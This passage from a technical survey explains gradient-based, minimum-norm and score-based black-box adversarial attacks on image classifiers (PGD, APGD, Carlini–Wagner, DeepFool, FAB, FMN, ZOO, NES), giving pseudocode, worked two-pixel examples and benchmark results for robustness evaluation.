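Kurakin and colleagues also built a targeted version. It subtracts the sign step for the target label, which lowers the loss for that label and makes the model more likely to predict it. They targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability, because they found that with a thousand classes, an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

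PGD generalises BIM in two ways. It starts from a random point in the allowed region, and after each step it projects back onto that region by moving to the nearest point in it. Under ℓ∞, projection is the same as BIM's clipping. Under ℓ2, projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε and keeps its direction. PGD uses the three constraints of Mądry's formulation and tries to maximise β over many steps.

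With η for the step size, N for the number of steps and R for the number of restarts, PGD runs as follows:

```
repeat R times:
    δ ← random perturbation with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat N times:
        v ← gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← δ + η · sign(v)              (ℓ∞)
            or δ + η · v / ‖v‖₂          (ℓ2)
        δ ← projection of δ onto ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε
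        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    if the model misclassifies x + δ: return x + δ
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Clipping comes last and cannot break the budget, since it only moves pixels back towards their original values. With δ starting at 0, R = 1 and the sign step, this attack is BIM. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues) treats the random start as the only difference between BIM and PGD, whereas *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the name PGD with or without a random start.

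The pseudocode tests only the last image of each run, as many implementations do. Cinà and colleagues point out that the last image isn't necessarily the best one. Their benchmark keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run.

#### Why the starting point matters

An attack that always starts at the original image follows the same path each time and can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points. Mądry and colleagues compared the maxima that PGD reached from different random starts. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. Some adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Such a perturbation lowers the loss under the linear approximation at that image, so FGSM could not have found it.

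Running the attack several times can lower accuracy even though the maxima have very similar loss values, because a slightly higher loss can change an image's predicted class. Against an adversarially trained network for MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps and 90.4% when the attacker picked the best of 20 runs for each image. With 100 steps and 20 runs, it was 89.3%.

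#### Choosing a step size

N steps of size η can move a pixel by at most Nη. Starting from the original image, a pixel must move ε to reach the edge of its allowed range, but after a random start it may have to move up to 2ε. The 40-step attack on MNIST used η = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, so a pixel that starts 0.3 too dark can end at most 0.1 above its original value, even if every step brightens it.

PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for classifiers of network traffic data. With a budget of 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 can use at most a third of the budget, while FGSM uses all of it in one step. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD matched FGSM and then overtook it. The paper recommends a step size of η = ε/N, which lets N steps just reach the edge of the budget if the attack starts from the original data and the gradient never changes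 sign.

Current settings usually allow more total movement. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of 0.25ε from each of three random starts, for a total reach of 5ε per start. At two queries per step, the gradients alone take 120 queries per image.

Steps can also be too large. In the curved example, with steps of 0.02, the second pixel jumps between 0.52 and 0.54 and never reaches the best value, 0.53, so more steps of the same size wouldn't help.

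The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. At each step it computes the best full-length perturbation s for the current gradient, using the formulas above, and replaces δ with the weighted average (1 − γ)δ + γs, with γ between 0 and 1. This average stays within the budget because both δ and s are within it. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that the plain version reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all three types of model and both datasets it tested. Two elaborate versions did worse than the plain one, possibly because their perturbations were extremely sparse.

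### Adjusting the step automatically: APGD

Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes and found that the loss levelled off after a few steps, except when the steps were extremely small, and those gave no better results in the end. PGD takes the same steps whether it has 20 left or 900, and whether or not the loss is still rising. APGD adapts to both, so the user chooses only the number of steps. Its constraints are the same as PGD's. The changes to the inner loop are:

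```
before the first step:
    η ← 2ε
    δ_best ← δ
at each step:
    z ← PGD's update of δ, after projection and clipping
    δ_new ← δ + 0.75 · (z − δ) + 0.25 · (δ − δ_previous)
    project and clip δ_new
    if L(x + δ_new, y) is the highest loss so far: δ_best ← δ_new
at each checkpoint:
    if fewer than 75% of steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss,
    or η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss
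       has not improved since:
        η ← η / 2
        continue from δ_best
```

The second term of the update is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move. The first step has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step. Under ℓ∞, a step of 2ε crosses a pixel's whole allowed range, so without momentum the attack would jump between the edges of that range until η shrank.

On the curved example with ε = 0.12, APGD starts from the original image, and its first step is the same as FGSM's, giving a score of 0.38. The gradient for the second pixel has then changed sign, and APGD moves that pixel from 0.62 to 0.47, which lowers the score to 0.155. The third step moves the pixel to 0.545 and lowers the score to about −0.014, so APGD succeeds in three steps, whereas PGD with steps of 0.02 needed six.

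The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6 points. In a 100-step run, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Early on, the attack explores the allowed region with large steps, and later it refines the best point it has found.

APGD explores for longer when it is given more steps, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are therefore a weaker attack than a run planned for 100 steps, and stopping APGD early in a benchmark will underestimate its strength.

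The ℓ1 version of APGD needs a different step because changing one pixel value at a time would be very slow. It moves the k pixel values with the largest gradients and then projects back onto the ℓ1 budget, as *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes.

In the original comparison, APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 defended models. Croce and Hein then combined two versions of APGD with the minimum-norm attack FAB and the search attack Square Attack to form AutoAttack, an ensemble that succeeds on an image if any of the four does.

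### Which loss to maximise

Cinà and colleagues note that most attacks now use one of three losses. Let z_y be the logit of the true class, p_y its probability, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ the logits in descending order.

- Cross-entropy: −ln p_y.
- Difference of logits (DL): the highest logit among the wrong classes, minus z_y.
- Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR): the DL divided by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎.

DL and DLR are positive exactly when the model is wrong, so achieving L(x*, y) ≥ β for any β above 0 guarantees an error. The same isn't true of cross-entropy, as the ten-class example showed. *SDM* reports a case from a real classifier, with two altered versions of one image, both within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The DL and DLR values below follow from the logits in the paper.

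| Result | True-class logit | Highest wrong logit | Cross-entropy | DL | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 1.438 | 1.036 | 1.196 | −0.402 | −0.358 |
| Attack succeeds | 2.864 | 3.367 | 1.057 | 0.503 | 0.135 |

The mismatch can grow with the number of classes. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) with a thousand classes, a correct prediction has a loss of about 6.9 and a wrong one only about 0.7. APGD as printed returns the point with the highest loss, so with cross-entropy it could pass through an adversarial example and return a point that is still classified correctly.

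Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which appears when the model is very confident. Its gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. Multiplying both logits of the original two-pixel classifier by a constant makes it more confident without changing any prediction:

| Multiplier | Lead of A's logit | Probability of B | Exact gradient | Signs in 32-bit arithmetic |
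|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | (−1.5, 1.1) | (−1, +1) |
| 10 | 5 | 0.0067 | (−0.27, 0.20) | (−1, +1) |
| 40 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | (−3.3 × 10⁻⁷, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷) | (0, +1) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | (−2.9 × 10⁻²¹⁴, 2.1 × 10⁻²¹⁴) | (0, 0) |

The sign step ignores the gradient's size, so a small gradient harms the attack only when rounding removes part or all of it. With a multiplier of 40, A's probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A program that computes 1 − p_A by subtraction then gets 0 and loses the term for A's logit, the only one that depends on the first pixel. FGSM with ε = 0.08 would then brighten only the second pixel. The score, before multiplication, would fall only to 0.26, and an attack that should have succeeded would fail. Repeated steps can recover from this, because A's lead shrinks as the second pixel brightens. With a multiplier of 1,000, B's probability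 also rounds to 0, so the attack has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 model on which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. APGD left 79.67% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 44.50% with DLR, although the DLR attack also had five random restarts.

DL avoids the problem in the two-pixel example because its gradient is always a positive multiple of (−4, 3). Its value still depends on the scale of the logits, while DLR's does not. For logits of 6, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, DL is −2 and DLR is −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes DL to −20 and leaves DLR at −0.4. DLR needs at least three classes, so it isn't defined for the two-pixel classifier.

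The targeted version of DLR replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's logit, and it also needs a new denominator. With the old one, if the true class ranked first and the target third, the numerator and denominator would be equal, so the loss would be constant at −1 and have zero gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use the highest logit minus the average of the third and fourth as the denominator.

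Other researchers have kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits. The MIFPE loss divides the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the gap becomes 1 and the gradient (−2.2, 1.6), whatever the multiplier. The gap of 1 was chosen by experiment. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this loss and instead derives the scaling that minimises the bound on the rounding error.

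*SDM* addresses the mismatch between loss and error by changing the loss during the attack. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class, much as PGD does. Later stages continue from there with a loss designed to raise the probability of the strongest wrong class relative to the true one. The paper argues that maximising the gap between those two probabilities from the start tends to leave the attack stuck in a local maximum.

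## Optimisation attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack minimises ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the condition that the model misclassifies x + δ. A gradient-based solver can't use this condition directly. The condition switches from false to true at the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, so its gradient is undefined there and zero everywhere else. In the two-pixel example, a tiny change to (0.5, 0.5) leaves the prediction at A whether it darkens or brightens a pixel, so the prediction alone gives the solver no direction to follow.

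The requirement that the image be misclassified has no useful gradient, so each attack in this family replaces it with something that does. L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner turn it into a penalty. DeepFool and FAB treat the decision boundary as flat near the current image. DDN, FMN and APGD-min optimise the loss within a limited radius and adjust the radius as they run. ALMA and PDPGD use a penalty whose weight changes during the run. σ-zero also replaces the ℓ0 norm, because a count of changed pixel values has no useful gradient either.

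### Penalties: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner

The L-BFGS attack, from Szegedy and colleagues, solves

minimise c‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, k), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where L is usually the cross-entropy for the target class k. The attack takes its name from its solver, which estimates the curvature of the objective from past gradients and can keep variables within fixed limits. A large c favours small perturbations and a small c favours misclassification. The attacker solves the problem for several values of c and searches for the one that gives the smallest successful perturbation.

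Carlini and Wagner put the constant on the other term and changed the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·P(x + δ), where P = max(maxᵢ≠ₖ zᵢ − zₖ, −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty P is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target and zero once the target leads, after which the objective depends only on the distance. A positive κ requires the target's logit to lead by κ, which gives a more confident error and usually a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner considered only targeted attacks. The library *Torchattacks* (2020) provides an untargeted version, which replaces the difference of logits with the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

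For the two-pixel classifier, this difference is the score g = 4x₁ − 3x₂, so the untargeted attack minimises δ₁² + δ₂² + c·max(g, 0). While g is positive, the minimum is at δ = (−2c, 1.5c), where g = 0.5 − 12.5c. With c = 0.02, the attack stops halfway to the boundary, at g = 0.25. With c = 0.04, it reaches the boundary at δ = (−0.08, 0.06), the smallest possible ℓ2 perturbation, with length 0.1. Any larger c gives the same solution, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary.

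On a real network, too large a c can still produce a needlessly large perturbation, because the first steps reduce the penalty almost regardless of distance and may lead to a part of the boundary far from the original image. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, the perturbation found with this c was within 5% of the smallest found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

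The attack also needs a way to respect the pixel limits, because its preferred solver, Adam, has none built in. Clipping after each step can interfere with Adam's momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead write the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise w, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image. A side effect is that pixels near black or white respond weakly. The derivative of a pixel value p with respect to w is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for p = 0.5 and about 0.02 for p = 0.99. The same small change in w therefore moves the grey pixel about 25 times as far.

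The full attack runs as follows:

```
for each value of c in a binary search:
    w ← arctanh(2x − 1), or the same for a random point near x
    repeat N times:
        x' ← ½(tanh(w) + 1)
        if the model predicts k for x' and x' is the closest so far:
            x_best ← x'
        w ← one Adam step that lowers ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · P(x')
    lower c if this run succeeded, raise it if not
round x_best to the 256 brightness levels
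if rounding undoes the attack: adjust pixel values one at a time
return x_best
```

This attack needs a lot of computation because it searches over c. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, which comes to 400,000 queries per image at two queries per step.

That comparison covered seven penalties on handwritten digits. With random targets and the tanh substitution, the difference of logits and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, with average ℓ2 sizes of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three penalties that used probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the penalty's gradient, which can change too much during a run for a single c to work throughout. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to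 start the search is about half a million times too large at the end.

The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions need further workarounds. For ℓ0, Carlini and Wagner run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each success, they fix the pixel whose change contributed least at its original value, stopping when the attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. For ℓ∞, the gradient of ‖δ‖∞ affects only the largest change. If two changes are nearly equal, the solver can shrink one while the other grows, then do the reverse, without making progress. The ℓ∞ version therefore penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

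### A flat approximation of the boundary: DeepFool and FAB

If the score is linear, no search is necessary, because a formula gives the nearest point on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the formula repeatedly to a linear approximation of the network. For two classes and a score g, each step under ℓ2 is

δ = −(g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂²) · ∇g(x).

In the two-pixel example, this is −(0.5/25) · (4, −3) = (−0.08, 0.06), the same perturbation that Carlini–Wagner finds, but in one step and without a constant to tune. The steepest direction depends on the norm, and the smallest ℓ1 change is (−0.125, 0).

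With more than two classes, there is a separate boundary with each wrong class, and DeepFool moves towards the one that appears nearest:

```
x' ← x;  y ← the class the model predicts for x
repeat until x' reaches or crosses a boundary:
    for each other class k:
        f_k ← z_k(x') − z_y(x')
        w_k ← ∇z_k(x') − ∇z_y(x')
    k ← the class with the smallest |f_k| / ‖w_k‖₂
    x' ← x' + (|f_k| / ‖w_k‖₂²) · w_k
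return x + 1.02 · (x' − x)
```

The class with the nearest boundary need not have the second-highest logit. If one class trails by 1 and its w has length 2, its boundary is an estimated 0.5 away. If another class trails by 2 and its w has length 10, its boundary is an estimated 0.2 away, so DeepFool moves towards that one. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither distance, so DeepFool avoids the rounding problems that cross-entropy has with very confident models.

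Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS attack and took 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for L-BFGS.

#### Why an attack must step past the boundary

The last line includes the factor 1.02 because the projection ends exactly on the boundary. At (0.42, 0.56), both logits of the two-pixel classifier are 1.68, so the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties or on a rounding error in the last digit. Lengthening δ by 2% to (−0.0816, 0.0612) lowers the score to −0.01, which makes the prediction B and increases the size of the perturbation from 0.1 to 0.102.

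Saving the image to a file may remove even this margin. Rounding each pixel to the nearest of 256 levels moves it by up to 1/510, which can raise the score by up to 7/510, or about 0.014. Carlini and Wagner's final adjustment, which changes one pixel value at a time, deals with this problem. Rounding matters most for the smallest perturbations, since it has little effect on an attack that changes every pixel by many brightness levels.

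#### FAB: staying close to the original image

Each DeepFool step moves towards the boundary from the current point, without accounting for the distance to the original image. On the curved classifier from the previous section, h(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 50(x₂ − 0.5)², the first step leads to (0.42, 0.56), where the score is still 0.18. Two more steps bring it almost exactly to the boundary, with a total perturbation of (−0.114, 0.037), whose length is 0.120. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.117. DeepFool's is longer because the first step brightened the second pixel too much and the later steps only partly corrected this.

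Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, address this with FAB. At each step, FAB projects two points onto the same flat approximation of the boundary, the current image and the original one, and moves to a weighted average of the results. The original image's projection gets the weight

α = min(d / (d + d₀), α_max),

where d and d₀ are the distances from the current and original images to the approximate boundary. Croce and Hein set α_max to 0.1 for small images. On the curved classifier, three such steps give a perturbation of (−0.114, 0.028), again almost on the boundary, with a length of 0.117.

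FAB also computes the nearest point on the flat boundary that respects the pixel limits, whereas DeepFool ignores the limits and clips afterwards. It lengthens each step, by 5% for small images, to cross the boundary sooner. When it finds an adversarial example, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues, while DeepFool stops. At the end, FAB interpolates between the best adversarial example and the original image to reduce the perturbation further if possible. It can also restart from random points at half the best example's distance from the original image.

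Both attacks need the gradient of every logit, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes. For such models, Croce and Hein use a version of FAB that considers only the boundary with one chosen class at a time, though any misclassification still counts as a success.

### An adaptive radius: DDN, FMN and APGD-min

An attacker can find the smallest perturbation by repeating a fixed-budget attack at different budgets. The attacks in this group avoid most of that work by changing the budget, here called the radius, after every step.

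*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduces DDN, which seeks the smallest adversarial perturbation under ℓ2. Each step follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, then rescales the perturbation to the current radius. DDN shrinks the radius if the result is adversarial and enlarges it otherwise, so the gradient determines only the perturbation's direction. DDN matched the best ℓ2 attacks of its time in far fewer steps.

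Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to all four norms with FMN. Rescaling to the full radius works badly for norms that favour sparse perturbations, because it restricts the directions the attack can explore. FMN therefore projects δ only if it is too large. It also replaces cross-entropy with L, the true class's logit minus the highest wrong one, which is negative when the model is wrong. With q for the index of the dual norm, the untargeted attack runs as follows:

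```
δ ← 0;  δ_best ← none
repeat K times:
    v ← gradient of L at x + δ
    if L(x + δ) ≥ 0:                            (not adversarial)
        if there is no δ_best yet: ε ← ‖δ‖ₚ + L(x + δ) / ‖v‖_q
        else: ε ← ε · (1 + γ)
    else:                                       (adversarial)
        if δ is the smallest success so far: δ_best ← δ
        ε ← the smaller of ε · (1 − γ) and ‖δ_best‖ₚ
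    δ ← δ − η · v / ‖v‖₂
    δ ← projection of δ onto ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    reduce γ and η
return δ_best
```

Until it finds an adversarial example, FMN estimates the distance to the boundary with the same linear approximation as DeepFool. After that, the radius oscillates around the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. Both γ and η follow a cosine curve down to nearly zero, so the oscillations shrink. The gradient step has a set ℓ2 length for every norm, and only the projection depends on the norm. For ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

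The two-pixel classifier is an awkward case for the linear estimate, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1. This takes δ to the boundary, where L is 0. FMN counts this as a failure, but the next estimate adds 0/5 to the radius, so in exact arithmetic FMN would stay there. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a later version that avoids this by starting with no limit on the radius.

Suppose this version uses ℓ2 with η fixed at 0.2 and γ at 0.3. Its first step gives a perturbation of length 0.2, which succeeds and sets the radius. The radius then changes to 0.14, 0.098, 0.127, 0.089, 0.116, 0.081 and 0.106. The attack fails at 0.098, 0.089 and 0.081, all below the true minimum of 0.1, and each success is smaller than the one before. FMN reduces γ because, if it stayed at 0.3, the radius would keep moving above and below the minimum by about the same proportion.

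FMN can also start from an image of another class. It then runs ten steps of binary search along the line between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary. This can help when the gradient around the original image is flat or noisy. Pintor and colleagues suspect that this problem affected some of their results on defended models.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD-min, which keeps APGD's update and checkpoints but adjusts the radius for each image much as FMN does. When the radius changes, the step size changes in proportion. At a checkpoint, APGD-min can halve the step size and continue from the smallest adversarial example so far, whereas APGD returns to the point with the highest loss. APGD-min works under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

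### Multipliers and proximal steps: ALMA and PDPGD

Carlini–Wagner reruns the whole attack for each new c, whereas a multiplier method adjusts the penalty's weight, usually written λ, during the attack. It raises λ while the model still classifies the image correctly and lowers λ once the model misclassifies it. The two-pixel objective ‖δ‖₂² + λg has its minimum at δ = (−2λ, 1.5λ). If λ starts at 0 and each update adds 0.04 times the current score g, λ becomes 0.02, then 0.03, then 0.035, halving its distance to the correct value of 0.04 each time.

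ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines such a multiplier with a penalty that grows faster the further the condition is from being met. The penalty makes the method more stable on curved problems, where a multiplier alone can swing back and forth. Scionis and colleagues use ALMA under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

PDPGD alternates between a step on δ and a step on λ, and it supports all four norms. It reduces the norm with a proximal step, which does not need the norm's gradient. Under ℓ1, the proximal step shrinks every pixel's change by the same amount and sets any smaller change to zero. With λ = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, the gradient step on the two-pixel classifier gives (−0.12, 0.09). Shrinking both changes by 0.1 leaves (−0.02, 0). Each repetition darkens the first pixel by another 0.02 and resets the second pixel's change to zero, so the attack moves towards the smallest ℓ1 perturbation,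 (−0.125, 0).

### A smooth count of changed pixels: σ-zero

σ-zero is an ℓ0 attack. It replaces the count of changed values with the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), where σ is a small constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change, but unlike the true count it rises smoothly in between. With σ = 0.001, the sum is 0.94 for (−0.125, 0) and 1.65 for (−0.08, 0.06), close enough to the true counts of 1 and 2 to rank them correctly.

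At (−0.08, 0.06), the slope of this sum is about twice as steep for the smaller change as for the larger one. Minimising the sum therefore tends to remove small changes and keep large ones, while a second term in the objective pushes the model towards an error. Minimising a smooth function rarely makes a change exactly zero, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold after a success and lowers it after a failure, much as FMN adjusts its radius.

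### Why L-BFGS, iterative FGSM and Carlini–Wagner differ

Carlini–Wagner had a reputation for producing strong adversarial examples slowly, and iterative FGSM (introduced above as BIM) for producing them quickly. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan et al., 2020) attributes the differences in strength and speed to the attacks' loss functions. "Strong" here refers to the model's confidence in the target class, not to the size of the perturbation.

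L-BFGS follows the gradient of the cross-entropy and iterative FGSM follows its sign. The gradient from the previous section, rearranged for a target class k, is

Σ pₘ(∇zₘ − ∇zₖ), summed over every class m other than k.

The weights pₘ add up to 1 − pₖ, so the gradient fades as the model becomes convinced of the target. Ozbulak and colleagues divide an attack into three stages:

- At the start, the model gives some other class at least 0.9. Nearly all the weight falls on that class, so each step lowers its logit and raises the target's at once.
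- In the middle, no class reaches 0.9. The weights spread over several classes and progress slows.
- At the end, the target has at least 0.9. The gradient approaches zero and the attack stalls.

The gradient of a loss made from logits doesn't fade in this way. Ozbulak and colleagues therefore expected cross-entropy to change the prediction sooner, and logit losses to reach higher confidence afterwards. Their theorem gives the gradient in the last stage as zero, but the gradient only approaches zero as pₖ approaches 1. At pₖ = 0.9, the weights still add up to 0.1. Taking the sign of the gradient delays the stall only until rounding makes the gradient zero.

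To test the argument, they attacked a ResNet-50 network with 1,000 ImageNet images for each of four losses, leaving out the rest of each attack, including the L-BFGS solver and the search over c. The logit loss raises only the target's logit, while the two-class version, modelled on Carlini–Wagner, also lowers the logit of the strongest rival. They multiplied every gradient by the same constant in one experiment, and in the other rescaled each step so that its absolute changes added up to the same total. The table gives the average number of steps before the prediction changed to the target.

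| Loss | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Logit of the target | 134 | 80 |
| Logits of two classes | 126 | 95 |

With the same multiplier, the sign version was fastest only because taking the sign makes its steps much larger. With equal steps, it was the slowest and plain cross-entropy was the fastest. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest ℓ2 perturbations. As predicted, though, the target's logit levelled off under both cross-entropy losses and rose further under the logit losses.

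The choice of loss hardly affected computing time, since 250 steps took between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds in the second experiment. Carlini–Wagner is slow because of its long search for the best perturbation.

The sign step's poor result depends on the norm, because Ozbulak and colleagues equalised the ℓ1 size of the steps and the sign step is the best one under ℓ∞. In the two-pixel example, with a total change of 0.07, the sign step lowers the score by 0.245 and a step along the gradient lowers it by 0.25. If the largest change is 0.07 instead, the sign step lowers it by 0.49 and the gradient step by about 0.44. On a real image, where gradients vary far more between pixels, the gap can be much wider in both cases. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that the sign version produced much smaller perturbations under ℓ∞.

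Their conclusion about cross-entropy is also limited to targeted attacks, the only kind they tested. An untargeted attack begins in the flat region where a targeted attack ends, because the model is already confident in the true class. On a defended CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, Croce and Hein found that PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million and using a larger step size reduced this to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

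The same formula casts doubt on part of Carlini and Wagner's explanation for their own results. They argued that cross-entropy, like the penalties that use probabilities, has a tiny gradient near the original image. The target's probability does have a tiny gradient there, but the cross-entropy for the target has its full gradient. Cross-entropy may instead have needed larger perturbations in their test because it keeps falling after the prediction has changed, which rewards a larger perturbation than necessary.

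Rounding can still remove the gradient in a targeted attack. Carlini and Wagner attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that made the logits roughly 100 times larger. The L-BFGS attack failed because its gradient rounded to zero, but the same solver worked with the difference of logits. The exact gradient is large at that point, so the failure came from computing it through probabilities that had rounded to 0 and 1.

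Later attacks use different losses. Pintor and colleagues chose the difference of logits for FMN because it is less prone to this kind of saturation. Scionis and colleagues ran APGD-min with both cross-entropy and DLR, then used an algorithm to build groups of attacks based on how much each attack improved the results per query. The algorithm selected both versions under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so each version found some smaller perturbations that the other missed.

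## Search attacks that do without the gradient

Two kinds of method search for adversarial examples without following the true gradient. Sampling attacks submit candidate images to the model and use the outputs to choose the next candidates. They need only black-box access, but when they fail, an adversarial example may still exist. Enumeration methods cover every image in a region, usually by reasoning about large groups of images at once, so if they finish without finding an adversarial example, the region contains none. Most need the network's weights.

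The three constraints are the same whether the attacker sees scores or only labels. An attacker who sees scores usually works within a fixed perturbation budget, as PGD does, while one who sees only labels usually looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can't compute a slope can still measure it. ZOO, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this for one pixel value at a time:

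∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here f is the loss, h is a small number, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In the two-pixel example, with h = 0.01, the score g is 0.54 after brightening the first pixel and 0.46 after darkening it, so the estimated slope is 0.08/0.02 = 4. The same test on the second pixel gives −3, so the attacker recovers the whole gradient with four queries.

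Estimating one gradient this way takes 2d queries for an image with d values, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. The second figure is more than 50 times the 10,000 queries that black-box benchmarks usually allow for an entire attack. ZOO therefore estimates the slope for only a small random batch of pixel values at each step and updates those.

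The rest of ZOO is the Carlini–Wagner attack with one change to the loss. A black-box attacker often sees probabilities but no logits, and ZOO compares the logarithms of those probabilities. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*, who use the same loss, explain that the logarithm keeps one dominant class from drowning out the others. There is also an exact reason for it to work well. Softmax turns each logit zᵢ into a probability pᵢ by exponentiating it and dividing by a sum that is the same for every class, so

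log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ.

Apart from rounding, the attacker gets back the difference of logits that Carlini and Wagner found so effective.

#### Random directions: NES

The attack known as NES (natural evolution strategies), from a 2018 paper by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, measures slopes along random directions that change every pixel at once. With Q directions u₁ to u_Q, drawn from a normal distribution, and a small distance σ, the estimate is

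v = (1 / 2σQ) · Σ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ.

Each term multiplies a direction by the slope along it. Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel classifier happens to draw (1, 1) and (1, −1). The slope of g is 1 along the first and 7 along the second, so the terms are (1, 1) and (7, −7), and their average is (4, −3), the exact gradient. With only the direction (1, 1), the estimate would be (1, 1). Moving against it would darken both pixels, which still lowers the score slightly, even though the second pixel should be brightened.

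NES feeds this estimate into a fixed-budget attack like PGD. The cost is 2Q queries per step, however large the image. Zhao and colleagues reduce it to Q + 1 by comparing every f(x + νuⱼ) with the same f(x), where ν is their small distance:

v = (d / νQ) · Σ [f(x + νuⱼ) − f(x)] · uⱼ.

The directions have length 1, and the factor d makes up for the small part of the gradient that each one captures. The attack uses Q = 20, so each step takes 21 queries, compared with 40 for NES with the same number of directions.

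The one-sided difference is less accurate than the two-sided difference when the score is curved. For example, the classifier h(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 50(x₂ − 0.5)² has a true slope of −3 with respect to the second pixel at the starting image. With a distance of 0.01, the one-sided difference gives −2.5, while the two-sided difference gives −3 because the errors on the two sides cancel.

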